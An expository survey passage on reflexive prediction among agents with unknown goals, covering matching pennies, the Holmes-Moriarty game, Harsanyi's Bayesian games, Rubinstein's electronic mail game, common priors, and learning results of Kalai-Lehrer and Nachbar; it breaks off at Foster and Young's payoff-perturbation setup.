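# Reflexivity in multi-agent environments where agents do not know one another's goals

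## Why predicting another agent differs from predicting nature

A setting is reflexive when an agent's predictions and choices affect the behaviour it is trying to predict, because other agents respond to those choices or anticipate them. Poker, price competition and two cars approaching the same junction are all reflexive. Weather forecasting is not, because a forecast of rain does not change the chance of rain. Prediction in reflexive settings is hardest when an agent does not know what the others want, because it then has little basis for working out how they will respond. Economists posed the problem of predicting agents who respond to one another in the 1920s, and game theory developed partly as an answer to it. Artificial intelligence researchers met it again when they began to put learning programs into environments with other learning programs.

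Social scientists use "reflexivity" more broadly, for the ways descriptions and forecasts of a society change it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an election forecast, which may bring out the trailing candidate's supporters.

### Agents, policies and equilibria

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward, describes an agent interacting with its environment in a loop. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probabilities of its possible actions, for every history it may have seen. Game theorists call a policy a "strategy" and a reward a "payoff". An agent's goal is whatever it is trying to maximise.

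Since outcomes are uncertain, a rational agent maximises expected utility. For each action, it weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then chooses the action with the highest total. When rewards arrive over many steps, later ones usually count for less. The agent is commonly modelled as maximising the expected value of (1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …), where r₁, r₂, … are the successive rewards and γ is a discount factor of at least 0 and less than 1.

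Bayesian updating is the standard way to learn from evidence. The agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each of its hypotheses. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the observation's probability under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. For example, if an agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to be biased so that it lands heads 80% of the time, then after seeing one head it will assign a probability of about 62% to the coin being biased.

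A best response is a policy that does as well as possible against given policies of the co-players, the other agents in the environment. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, where each policy is a best response to the others, so no agent can do better by changing only its own policy.

### Matching pennies and three assumptions

Matching pennies is the simplest game in which prediction goes wrong. Two players each show a coin, heads or tails, at the same moment. One player, the matcher, wins the other's penny if the coins match and loses a penny if they differ. No pair of definite moves is an equilibrium, because whoever is losing would rather switch. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads and tails with equal probability. A matcher who does this wins half the rounds on average, whatever the other player does.

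In matching pennies, a player can easily avoid losing on average by choosing at random. To win more than half the time, the player has to predict the opponent's moves. Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia (2015) point out in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies* that it can be arbitrarily hard to recognise that an opponent's moves are not random. Most prediction methods also rest on assumptions that fit a biased coin much better than they fit a player.

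An environment is *stationary* if its rules of response do not change over time. Suppose the co-player has shown heads in 70 of the first 100 rounds. If the co-player were a bent coin, the matcher should now show heads every time and expect to win about 70% of the rounds. But a co-player who is also learning will notice the run of heads and switch to tails. The 70% figure was correct for the past rounds, but it stopped being reliable for future ones because the matcher acted on it.

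In a Markov decision process, the usual model of an environment, the probability of the next state depends on the current state and action, not on the policy that chose the action. Trivedi and colleagues argue that this no longer holds once people, institutions or other programs observe a policy and adapt to it. The transition probabilities then depend on the policy, even though the laws of physics have not changed. For example, if the matcher in matching pennies plays against a biased coin, the coin lands heads at the same rate whether the matcher follows a rule or chooses at random. A co-player who has worked out the matcher's rule will adapt their choices to it.

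Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) partly address this problem in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* by letting the environment's response depend on the whole history. The co-players' policies, including how they learn, then become part of each agent's personal environment. But an agent that models only what lies outside itself still leaves itself out, and its co-players may be modelling it. They therefore also study embedded agents, which treat themselves as part of the world they model.

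If a Bayesian agent's prior gives the true environment some positive probability, however small, the agent's predictions converge on the truth, even in environments that change. But a matcher might consider only hypotheses of the form "the co-player shows heads with some fixed probability". If the co-player is in fact responding to the matcher, none of these hypotheses is true, and no amount of data will make one true. Adding hypotheses may not help, because the matcher will then play differently, and the co-player will respond differently too. The condition that the prior gives positive probability to the policies co-players actually follow is called the "grain of truth" condition.

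A forecaster playing matching pennies as the matcher could count the co-player's past moves and bet on the more frequent one, choosing heads when the counts are equal. A Bayesian would do the same if they thought the co-player was a coin of unknown bias and initially favored neither heads nor tails. But a co-player who applies the same rule to the same record can work out what the forecaster is about to show and show the opposite.

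In the first round the forecaster shows heads and the co-player shows tails. The record now favours tails, so the forecaster shows tails and the co-player shows heads. The counts are then level again, and the cycle repeats. After 100 rounds the co-player has shown 50 heads and 50 tails, and the forecaster has lost every round. Yet going by the record, the forecaster had at least an even chance of winning each round, and a two-in-three chance in the fourth, after two tails in three rounds. Against the same sequence of moves, tossing a coin would have won about 50 rounds, and showing heads every time would have won 50.

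The co-player's moves alternate perfectly, but the alternation is a by-product of the forecaster's own rule. Against a fixed alternating sequence, the forecaster could win every round by showing the opposite of the co-player's last move. If the forecaster adopts that rule here and the co-player can compute it too, the alternation ends and the forecaster keeps losing. *Conditional Universal Consistency* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1995) gives the general argument that an opponent who predicts the next action can defeat any deterministic procedure.

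Randomising slightly around the frequency rule removes this weakness. Fudenberg and Levine describe randomised rules that, however the co-player chooses, do about as well on average in the long run as if the player had known the overall frequencies of heads and tails in advance. But this guarantee treats the co-player's record as fixed, ignoring how it might have differed had the player acted otherwise. They illustrate the gap with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. Defecting scores higher in any single round whatever the other player does, so "always defect" meets their standard. Yet both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, and against tit-for-tat, a policy that copies the other player's previous move, always defecting scores much lower than steady cooperation would. So reflexivity matters outside contests as well, since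 an agent that ignores its effect on a co-player can miss gains for both.

### Holmes, Moriarty and the regress

The economist Oskar Morgenstern probably gave the first clear statement of the problem in a 1928 book on economic forecasting, and he returned to it in a 1935 article on perfect foresight. His example came from Conan Doyle. Sherlock Holmes is on a train from London to Dover, hoping to escape to the Continent. Professor Moriarty, who means to kill him, has seen him leave and can follow by special train. The only stop on the way is Canterbury. Holmes should get off there if Moriarty will go on to Dover. But Moriarty can foresee this and stop at Canterbury, in which case Holmes should stay on, and Moriarty can foresee that too. Each further step reverses the previous conclusion, and the reasoning has no natural end.

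Morgenstern asked what would happen if both men had perfect foresight. According to Mises Wire's *The Origin of Games*, he concluded that they would be reduced to robots, each knowing what both would do and who must lose, with nothing left to decide. He did not think methods borrowed from physics would carry over to such cases. In 1970 he wrote that atoms and stars may collide, but "they do not fight each other; they do not collaborate".

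The mathematician John von Neumann had an answer, the minimax theorem, which he published in the same year as Morgenstern's book. It concerns zero-sum games between two players, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. In every such game with finitely many moves, each player has a policy, often a randomised one, that secures a certain average result against anything the opponent does, and the two guarantees meet at a single number, the value of the game. Morgenstern learned of the result after his 1935 article, and the two men later worked the train journey out in their joint book on game theory. Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, reproduces their payoffs to Moriarty, which Holmes wants to keep as low as possible:

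| | Holmes gets off at Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty gets off at Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty gets off at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

If Holmes goes on to Dover with probability q, Moriarty expects 100q from Dover and −50q + 100(1 − q) from Canterbury. These are equal when q is 0.4, and both are worth 40. At any other q, one of the stations is worth more than 40 to Moriarty, so 0.4 is the best Holmes can do against someone who may anticipate him. The same calculation for Moriarty gives him a 0.6 probability of going to Dover. With these probabilities, Holmes dies 48% of the time, reaches the Continent 16% of the time, and is left alive at Canterbury 36% of the time.

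According to Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes*, if Holmes and Moriarty both toss a coin, Holmes dies half the time, but his average loss is 37.5, slightly less than 40. However, Moriarty would not keep tossing, because going straight to Dover is worth 50 to him against a Holmes who tosses a coin.

Randomising stops the regress because Moriarty gains nothing from knowing Holmes's policy, even if he knows that Holmes has exactly a 0.4 chance of staying on the train past Canterbury. These probabilities describe the position before the journey, which then has one definite outcome. Carter points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern slip on this point in a footnote that describes Holmes as 48% dead when the train pulls out. In Conan Doyle's story, Holmes gets off at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's train go by. Both men make their more likely choice,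 and Carter finds no game-theoretic fault in either.

Holmes needs to know only his own payoffs to guarantee his result. His average loss is 40 whichever station Moriarty chooses, and whatever his reason. The predicted figure of 0.6 for Moriarty, however, follows only if Moriarty's gains are Holmes's losses and both men know it. Where that fails, the safe policy can be a poor one. If Moriarty has an appointment in Dover and will go there regardless, and Holmes knows this, Holmes can get off at Canterbury and lose nothing, while under the safe policy he still loses 40 on average. Similarly, if both players in matching pennies win when the coins match, tossing a coin wins half the rounds, but two players who knew that they wanted the same thing could settle on heads and win them all.

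### Goals, beliefs and policies

Not knowing a co-player's goal is different from not knowing its beliefs or its policy. Foster and Young (2012) model the three separately in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*. A player's goal is represented by a payoff function, its beliefs by a forecast that assigns probabilities to the others' next moves after every history, and its policy by a strategy. If the player is rational, its payoffs and forecast together determine its strategy, apart from ties.

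Anyone who knew a co-player's whole policy could predict its actions without knowing what it wants or believes. But a record of play covers only the situations that arose, and co-players with very different goals and beliefs can produce the same record. For example, a co-player that keeps showing heads may want to match and expect heads, or want to mismatch and expect tails. If the co-player sees the other player, who wants to match, switch from tails to heads, it will keep showing heads if it wants to match and switch to tails if it wants to mismatch.

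Nobody can deduce what a rational co-player will do from its rationality and beliefs alone. A rational co-player chooses what is best for it given what it expects, but its rationality doesn't determine what it counts as best. Knowing roughly whether its interests align with one's own is not enough either. Foster and Young show this by changing the prizes in matching pennies. When the prize is one dollar, and the players value money in proportion to its amount, each can predict the other's policy, which is to play heads or tails with equal probability, but not the other's next move. In the changed game, the prizes are snacks. If both players show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, a milk shake. If A shows heads and B tails, A buys B a coke, and in the opposite case a bag of chips. A still wants to match and B still wants to differ, but neither knows how much the other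 likes each prize.

Suppose that B likes a coke three times as much as chips, ignoring what each costs. If A shows heads with probability p, B expects 3p from tails and 1 − p from heads. B is indifferent only when p is one quarter, so that is A's equilibrium policy. If B liked the two equally, it would be one half. Each agent's equilibrium policy thus depends on the other's tastes. If A guesses B's tastes wrongly and plays even odds, B has a reason to show tails every time, but B may act differently if B has guessed A's tastes wrongly. To predict B's next move, A needs to know what B wants and also what B expects of A, which depends on what B thinks A wants.

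## Unknown goals as types, and beliefs about beliefs, 1967 to 1989

Until the late 1960s, game theorists worked almost entirely on games in which every player knew everyone's payoffs. The economist John Harsanyi thought that an infinite regress had kept them from going further. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, described two players who know their own payoffs but not each other's. What player 1 does depends on what she thinks player 2's payoffs are, which Harsanyi called her first-order expectation. It also depends on her second-order expectation, about what player 2 thinks her payoffs are, on her third-order expectation, about player 2's second-order one, and so on without end. The number of expectations grows with the number of players. In a group of five, each player has to form 4 first-order expectations and 16 second-order ones.

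### Nature's lottery

Harsanyi's solution was to treat each player's private information as the result of a lottery. A player's type represents all of this information, both the player's goal and its beliefs about the others. At the start of the game, nature draws a type for every player from a probability distribution called the common prior, which all the players know. Each player then learns only its own type.

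This treats an unknown goal as the unknown outcome of a chance event, which game theorists already knew how to handle. Poker players, for example, cannot see each other's cards but know what is in the deck. In the snack version of matching pennies, B's taste for coke would be part of B's type. A would not know B's taste but would know how likely each possible taste was.

The common prior also deals with the regress of beliefs about beliefs. Once a player knows its own type, it can work out the probability of each type the others might have. Each of those types would make the same calculation about the first player, so the prior determines every further level of belief. Harsanyi's example was two firms competing on price, where neither knows the other's costs or how much the other knows about its own costs. For each firm, one chance event fixes its costs and financial resources, and another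 fixes what it learns about its rival. Both firms know the joint distribution of these four events, but each sees only its own two. The same method covers uncertainty about which actions another player can take, because an unavailable action is equivalent to one with a payoff so bad that the player would never choose it.

A Bayesian game therefore has five parts: the players, the actions open to each, the possible types of each, a payoff function for each that may depend on everyone's actions and types, and the prior p over combinations of types. A policy gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each type the player might turn out to be. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every type of every player does as well as it can given the others' policies. In symbols, a player i of type tᵢ chooses the action a that maximises

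Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ), t),

where t₋ᵢ stands for the other players' types, s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ) for what their policies prescribe for those types, t for everyone's types together, and uᵢ for player i's payoff. The sum runs over all the types the others might have.

Harsanyi credited the economist Reinhard Selten with another way to picture this, in which each possible type is a separate player who picks an action in advance, and the lottery then selects which of them play. Two players with two possible types each become four players, two of whom play. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is then an ordinary Nash equilibrium among the types.

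### An example with two well-disposed players

Suppose Ann and Ben can each cooperate or play safe. If both cooperate, each gets 4. A player who cooperates alone gets 0, and a player who plays safe gets 3 whatever the other does. If Ann thinks Ben will cooperate with probability q, cooperating is worth 4q to her, so she should cooperate only if q is at least 3/4.

A player with these payoffs is well disposed. An ill-disposed player gains nothing from cooperation and always plays safe. Suppose it is common knowledge that each player is well disposed with probability 0.8, independently of the other. If well-disposed players cooperate, a well-disposed Ann expects 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 from cooperating, which is more than the 3 she gets from playing safe. The same is true for Ben, so it is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium for well-disposed players to cooperate and ill-disposed players to play safe. Everyone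 playing safe is also an equilibrium, because nobody gains by cooperating if they expect the other player to play safe.

Suppose that both are well disposed and each still gives the other a 0.8 chance of being so, but Ann believes that Ben puts her chance at only 0.5. If Ben did think that, he could expect at most 0.5 × 4 = 2 from cooperating, so he would play safe. Ann therefore plays safe too. If Ben doesn't know about her worry and cooperates, he gets 0. Cooperation fails because Ann is wrong about what Ben believes, even though she still correctly thinks he is probably well disposed.

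Ann doesn't have to be certain that Ben doubts her, either. Suppose she gives probability r to a well-disposed Ben doubting her in this way, and is sure that he will otherwise cooperate. She then puts the chance that he cooperates at 0.8(1 − r), which falls below 3/4 once r exceeds 1/16. The doubt can also be deeper. If Ann thinks that Ben thinks that she puts his chance at 0.5, she expects him to expect her to play safe, and both steps of the argument apply again. A Bayesian game can represent all of these cases by giving Ben and Ann more types, one for each set of beliefs that matters.

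### The universal type space

Harsanyi assumed that types could summarise the whole hierarchy of beliefs, but it wasn't obvious that a suitable set of types always exists. A type includes beliefs about the other players' types, which include beliefs about the first player's type, so the definition is circular. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*, avoided the circularity by building the hierarchy from the bottom up.

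The construction starts with a set S of everything the players might be uncertain about in the game itself, including all the payoff functions. A first-level belief is a probability distribution over S. A second-level belief is a joint probability distribution over S and the players' first-level beliefs, and so on. These levels form a hierarchy, which is coherent if each player is certain of its own beliefs and its higher-level beliefs agree with its lower-level ones. For example, if Ann gives probability 0.6 to "Ben is well disposed and trusts me" and 0.2 to "Ben is well disposed and doubts me", her first-level belief must give 0.8 to "Ben is well disposed".

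Mertens and Zamir proved that the limit of this construction is a set T of types with the property Harsanyi needed. With n players, each type in T corresponds to one probability distribution over S × Tⁿ⁻¹, that is, over the facts of the game and the types of the other n − 1 players, and every such distribution corresponds to a type. A complete state of the world is a point of S together with one type per player. Any other model of the players' beliefs, once redundant distinctions are removed, appears inside this universal space. Their proof requires S to be compact, as any finite set is. Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, later showed that a universal type space exists without such topological conditions.

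So describing agents by types loses no generality. But the universal space is enormous even when S has only two elements, so Mertens and Zamir also proved that finite models can approximate any closed part of it as closely as one likes. Closeness here means agreement, to within a small error, on finitely many levels of belief. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 that agents whose beliefs are close in this sense may still act differently.

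### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein's example depends on common knowledge, which Aumann had defined formally in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). An event is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann gave an equivalent test that uses chains of states. A chain starts at the true state, and each step leads to a state that one of the two people, alternating, could not rule out if the current state were the true one. The event is common knowledge exactly when it holds in every state that such a chain can reach.

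In the version of the game in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, the players are Lizzi and Joanna. The world is in state 1 with probability 0.51 and in state 2 with probability 0.49, and only Lizzi sees which. Each then chooses A or B. Let the payoffs be as follows:

| | Both choose A | Both choose B | They choose differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2 each | 0 each | 0 for A, −4 for B |
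| State 2 | 0 each | 2 each | 0 for A, −4 for B |

The players would like to choose A in state 1 and B in state 2, but choosing B alone is dangerous. If the state were common knowledge, they could each earn 2 every time.

In state 2, Lizzi's computer automatically sends Joanna's a message. Joanna's computer confirms receipt, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and this continues until a message gets lost. Each message has a small probability ε of getting lost. Each player sees only how many messages her own computer has sent. If ε is one in a thousand, the computers exchange a thousand messages on average, so both players will usually know that they are in state 2, know that the other knows, and so on for hundreds of levels.

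Yet there is only one equilibrium in which Lizzi chooses A in state 1, where A never does worse for her than B, and in it both players always choose A. The proof goes up one message at a time:

1. If Joanna has received nothing, either the world is in state 1 or Lizzi's first message went missing. State 1 has a probability of more than one half, and Lizzi chooses A there, so Joanna does best with A.
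2. If Lizzi has sent one message and had no reply, either her message went missing or Joanna's reply did. The first is slightly more likely, because a reply can get lost only if the message before it arrived. In that case Joanna has received nothing and chooses A. With a chance of more than one half of facing A, Lizzi expects less than −1 from B, whereas A gives her 0.
3. If Joanna has sent one reply and heard no more, it is again slightly more likely that her own message went missing than that Lizzi's next one did. By step 2, Lizzi then chooses A, so Joanna does too.

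The same reasoning applies to every later message. After ten messages, Lizzi cannot rule out that Joanna has sent only nine. If Joanna had sent nine, she could not rule out that Lizzi had sent only nine, and Aumann's chain continues down to zero messages and state 1. So it never becomes common knowledge that the world is in state 2, however many messages they exchange. On average the players earn 1.02 each, the same as they would get by always choosing A without any messages.

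The confirmations prevent the players from coordinating on B. If Lizzi's computer could send only one message and Joanna's could not reply, there would be an equilibrium in which Lizzi chooses B in state 2 and Joanna chooses B if the message arrives. When ε is one in a thousand, Lizzi expects 2 × 0.999 − 4 × 0.001 = 1.994 from B in state 2, and both players earn almost 2 on average. When replies are possible, though, a missing reply gives the sender a reason to doubt that the message arrived.

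Later work shows that the result holds in some other settings but not in all. *Faulty Communication* extends the failure to more realistic timing of messages and to more than two players. In *Coordination in an Email Game Without "Almost Common Knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players symmetrically, and they can coordinate on the riskier but better action if messages rarely fail. With the payoffs above, a player who receives the mediator's message should choose B if the other player would do the same on receiving it and the chance that the other's copy was lost is less than one in three. Common knowledge is therefore sufficient for coordination but not always necessary. Each player's choice depends on how likely they think the other is to act, and a chain of confirmations can keep that probability below the threshold at every step. The argument also assumes that players reason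 through the entire chain, which is not the case in models that cut the hierarchy off at a finite depth.

### Where a common prior could come from

Harsanyi's lottery requires that each type's beliefs about the others come from conditioning a single distribution, the common prior, on that type. Mertens and Zamir showed that this generally fails even with two players and two types each. Suppose a well-disposed Ann and a well-disposed Ben each give the other a 0.8 chance of being well disposed. In any common prior, "both are well disposed" must then be four times as likely as "only Ann is" and four times as likely as "only Ben is", so the last two are equally likely. An ill-disposed Ann and an ill-disposed Ben must therefore give each other the same chance of being well disposed. If her figure is 0.5 and his is 0.6, no common prior exists, although neither has made an error in reasoning.

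One justification for a common prior is that the lottery describes something real. Harsanyi suggested taking the view of an outside observer who knows only what all the players know, and thinking of the players as drawn from populations of people with different costs, resources and information. If Ann and Ben both know that 80% of the people in their trade are well disposed, a common prior of 0.8 is reasonable. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, Harsanyi advised using models with a common prior unless there was a special reason not to.

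The other, more ambitious justification is what Aumann called the "Harsanyi doctrine", the view that differences in probabilities should come only from differences in information, since people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for disagreeing. Aumann then proved that if two people have the same prior and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the evidence behind them is quite different. The proof uses the smallest event that is common knowledge. Each person's probability for the original event is the same throughout this smallest event, so it must equal the prior probability of the original event given the smallest one. Since they share a prior, that number is the same for both.

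Aumann saw that this could count against the doctrine, because people who respect each other's opinions keep disagreeing. He didn't consider this conclusive, since each may suspect the other of systematic bias. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists let each person have their own utilities but not their own probabilities, when the standard theory of rational choice derives both separately for each person. *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* raises a more basic difficulty. If the model is only a way of writing down the players' present beliefs, the stage at which they held a common prior never happened, and it is unclear what it means to assume one. If that stage is supposed to be real, the model is no longer distinctively Bayesian.

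One reply is that betting can make people's probabilities agree. Suppose Ann gives an event probability 2/3 and Ben gives it 1/3. A bookmaker can buy from Ben, for 0.40, a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, sell it to Ann for 0.60, and keep 0.20 whatever happens. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* derives a common prior by requiring that the gambles the players accept, taken together, allow no such sure profit. This grounds the prior in behaviour, but the players' choices need no longer be statistically independent, as they are in a Nash equilibrium. The argument also gives little help to strangers who have never bet with each other.

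Another reply is that the common prior assumption restricts beliefs less than it appears to. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, considered an asset worth either 1 or 2. Its owner gives probability 2/3 to the lower value, and a possible buyer gives it 1/3. The owner therefore values the asset at 4/3 and the buyer at 5/3, so both expect to gain from a sale at 3/2. With a common prior, risk-neutral traders could never have common knowledge of such a gain. But for any number N, Lipman built a model with a common prior in which the owner and buyer have the same beliefs as in this example up to level N, and know up to level N that both expect to gain. More generally, in finite models, a common prior restricts finitely many levels of belief only by requiring the players to agree on what has zero probability.

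This helps defenders of the common prior, since almost any beliefs people could actually report are compatible with one. But it also means that the assumption mainly restricts beliefs about beliefs at levels nobody could check, and Rubinstein's game shows that behaviour can depend on those levels. Theory is still possible without a common prior. Selten's version of the game, with one player per type, works even when beliefs are inconsistent, and *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes the claim that "anything can happen" once theorists drop the assumption.

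The case for a common prior is weaker still for artificial agents from different makers. Two companies that release negotiating programs may each choose a prior from their own data and guesses, so the programs' beliefs can differ for reasons other than the information they have received. The population argument would apply if both companies used the same public statistics about the programs in circulation, but there may be no such statistics for a new kind of program. One could treat the maker's choices as part of the type and include them in the lottery, but the makers would then need to agree on how likely each design was. Even giving both programs the same prior would not be enough, because Harsanyi's players also need to know what the prior is. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* points out that the usual argument for common priors supports only the claim that rational agents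 update on the same prior. It doesn't show that they know what that prior is, let alone that this is common knowledge.

### Having consistent beliefs and acquiring them

Even where a common prior is plausible, the theory begins with agents who already have beliefs. A type in the universal space comes with a complete hierarchy of beliefs, and the construction does not explain how an agent could arrive at it. In *Coherent Behavior in Games*, Nau and McCardle (1990) objected on related grounds to theories of rational play that start from priors or hierarchies of beliefs.

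In equilibrium, players must also correctly expect the policies that the others follow. The prior does not determine which equilibrium to expect, so Ann and Ben could both know the 0.8 figure and still fail to cooperate if one expected the cooperative equilibrium and the other the safe one.

Aumann described one way that people's beliefs can converge. Two people start with the same prior about a coin, under which every bias is equally likely. One sees a single toss land heads and the other sees a different toss land tails, so their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. If they tell each other these probabilities, and both know that each saw one toss, each can work out what the other saw and both will move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, a probability of 2/3 might come from one head or from three heads and a tail, and they may need several rounds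 of exchange before they agree.

This depends on a shared prior and on honest reports. If Ben is ill disposed but would gain from Ann's cooperation, he has good reason to say that he is well disposed. Agents who cannot trust each other's reports have to learn from each other's actions, and in the 1990s game theorists turned to the question of whether agents could learn enough from repeated play.

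## Can players who do not know each other's payoffs learn to predict each other? 1991 to 2006

The economist James Jordan studied an early version of this question in 1991. In his model, as in Harsanyi's lottery, nature draws each player's payoff function once. The players then repeat the same game indefinitely and see every move. They are in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium from the start, so each already knows what every type of co-player would do, which is a large part of what they might have had to learn. Each only has to find out which type it faces. According to the survey article *Belief Learning*, play in such a model eventually looks like a Nash equilibrium of the true game to an observer who knows the true payoffs.

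### The grain of truth theorem

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) drops this assumption. Each player knows its own payoffs, but need not know anyone else's, and starts with a prior over the policies its co-players might follow. These priors can differ between players. As the game goes on, each player updates by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to its beliefs. The only further requirement, called a grain of truth, is that each prior must give positive probability to the policies the others actually follow. Kalai and Lehrer proved that the players then learn to predict the course of play, and that for any ε greater than zero, play eventually comes close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing its policy.

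The prediction half of the theorem follows from a bound on total forecasting error. If a player gives the true policies a prior probability of w, it gives any sequence of moves at least w times the true probability. Each round's error can be measured as the expected logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the forecast. The expected total of these errors is then at most ln(1/w), even over infinitely many rounds. When w is one in a million, this limit is 13.8. Forecasting 50% when the true probability is 90% is an error of 0.37, so a player can expect to make an error of that size in at most about 37 rounds. Once the forecasts are accurate, players who best respond to them are close to equilibrium.

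The forecasts need to be accurate only for situations that arise. A player who never defects may always be wrong about how its co-player would react to a defection. *Belief Learning* explains that the result still holds, because one can change the policies in situations that never occur so that they form an approximate equilibrium with the same play. The theorem also does not determine which equilibrium the players reach, and repeated games between patient players usually have very many. Sandroni and Werlang, in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, showed that the result also depends on the infinite horizon, since the same condition does not guarantee approximate Nash play in games with a long but finite number of rounds.

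It is harder to say when players could have a grain of truth. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example in which both players have one. Ann and Ben play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Policy t cooperates until step t or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and defects from then on. Policy ∞ defects only if the other player has defected. Ann and Ben each consider only these policies possible.

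As long as nobody has defected, Ann only has to decide when to defect. Once either player defects, Ben will defect forever, and her best response is to do the same. So whatever her prior, one of the policies in the set is a best response to it, and the same is true for Ben. If both priors give positive probability to every policy in the set, both have a grain of truth.

For example, suppose that each player gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The discount factor is 0.6. Ann thinks that Ben is following either policy 10 or policy ∞, which look the same until step 10. If she defects at step 9, her discounted total from then on is 6.5 in either case. If she keeps cooperating for as long as Ben does, she gets 7.5 against policy ∞ but only 3.9 against policy 10. She therefore defects at step 9 if she thinks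 policy 10 is more than about 28% likely. In general, the two players either cooperate forever or, after some step, both defect forever, and both outcomes are Nash equilibria.

Now add tit for tat to the policies they consider, and suppose Ann is almost certain that Ben is playing it. Tit for tat goes back to cooperating after she does. Against it, always cooperating is worth 7.5 to her and always defecting is worth 6.5, but alternately defecting and cooperating is worth about 7.8. Neither tit for tat nor any policy t alternates like this, so if Ben's prior covers only these policies, he gives Ann's actual policy a probability of zero, and the theorem no longer applies.

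Ben could add the alternating policy, but then the set would need to contain best responses to beliefs that include that policy, and so on. Leike and colleagues observe that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it models, but two agents that model each other cannot each be more powerful than the other. The grain of truth problem is to find a reasonably large set of policies that contains best responses to beliefs about that same set.

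### Nachbar's four conditions

The economist John Nachbar proved in 1997 that there is a general obstacle here. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, extended the result to players who randomise and who only approximately maximise their payoffs. For each player, take the set of policies that its co-player considers possible. Nachbar's conditions on these sets come down to four:

- Learnability: if both players follow policies from their sets, each learns to forecast the other's next move about as well as if it knew the other's policy.
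- Caution and symmetry: if a policy is in one player's set, simple variations on it are in both sets. An example is the same rule with heads and tails swapped.
- Purity: for each policy that randomises, the set also contains a deterministic version, which always picks an action that the original would have picked with at least some minimum probability.
- Consistency: each player's set contains a policy that is a best response, or nearly one, to that player's own beliefs.

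No beliefs satisfy all four conditions in a large class of repeated games, including matching pennies. The published version, *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2005), groups the middle conditions under the name CSP.

Suppose that each player in matching pennies thinks the other is a coin with an unknown bias. If the players were such coins, each would learn the other's bias, so learnability holds. Caution, symmetry and purity hold too, since the possible biases include "always heads" and "always tails". But neither player behaves like a coin, because each shows whichever side its current estimate favours, and this changes as the record of play grows. Both are therefore certain of something false, and Nachbar compares them to players who are each sure of being more sophisticated than the other. Richer beliefs have the same problem. For example, if each player thinks the other remembers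 only the last k rounds, the best response requires remembering more than k rounds.

In the proof, each deterministic policy in the matcher's set has what Nachbar calls an "evil twin", a policy for the co-player that does the same calculation and shows the opposite side. Caution and symmetry ensure that the twin is among the policies the matcher considers possible. Learnability then implies that a matcher who played the original policy against the twin would eventually forecast the twin's moves accurately, and so would expect to lose nearly every round. The matcher could break even by tossing a coin, so continuing with the original policy cannot be a best response. This rules out every deterministic policy in the set. Purity then rules out the randomised ones, because if a randomised policy were nearly optimal, its deterministic version would be too.

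In a game where each player wants to choose differently from the other, the evil twin is an identical copy. Games with a dominant action can avoid this problem. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is one such game, so the set of policies in Ann and Ben's example could work.

Each way around the problem has a drawback. If each player is certain that the other tosses a fair coin every round, and both do so, their beliefs are learnable and consistent, but they rule out even the possibility that the other always shows heads. To have a grain of truth, players must exclude policies that a cautious person would consider, which amounts to some coordination before the game begins. Dropping the purity requirement lets players consider more policies. In Leike and colleagues' later solution, agents can consult a randomising oracle about each other, and the set of policies contains its own best responses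 but typically not deterministic versions of them.

Norman (2022) argues that Nachbar's version of learnability is too strong. For play to converge to equilibrium, players need to learn only optimal play, not every policy they consider possible. With this weaker requirement, consistent beliefs exist in many of the games that Nachbar's result covers, including coordination games. *Belief Learning* also stresses that inconsistent beliefs do not prevent convergence. In many games, variants of the "unknown coin" rule lead to equilibrium even though each player is wrong about what kind of policy the other follows. So Nachbar's theorem limits how far sensible prior beliefs can justify learning, but it does not show that learning fails.

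### Why exact indifference has probability zero

Foster and Young obtained a stronger negative result by making the players uncertain about each other's goals. They did not restrict the players' priors or how the players learn from the moves they observe. Their main example is matching pennies with payoffs close to 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Before play begins, each player's payoff for each of the four outcomes changes by a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution on the interval from −λ/2 to λ/2. Everyone knows the distribution, but each player learns only their own amounts, which stay fixed for the whole repeated game.

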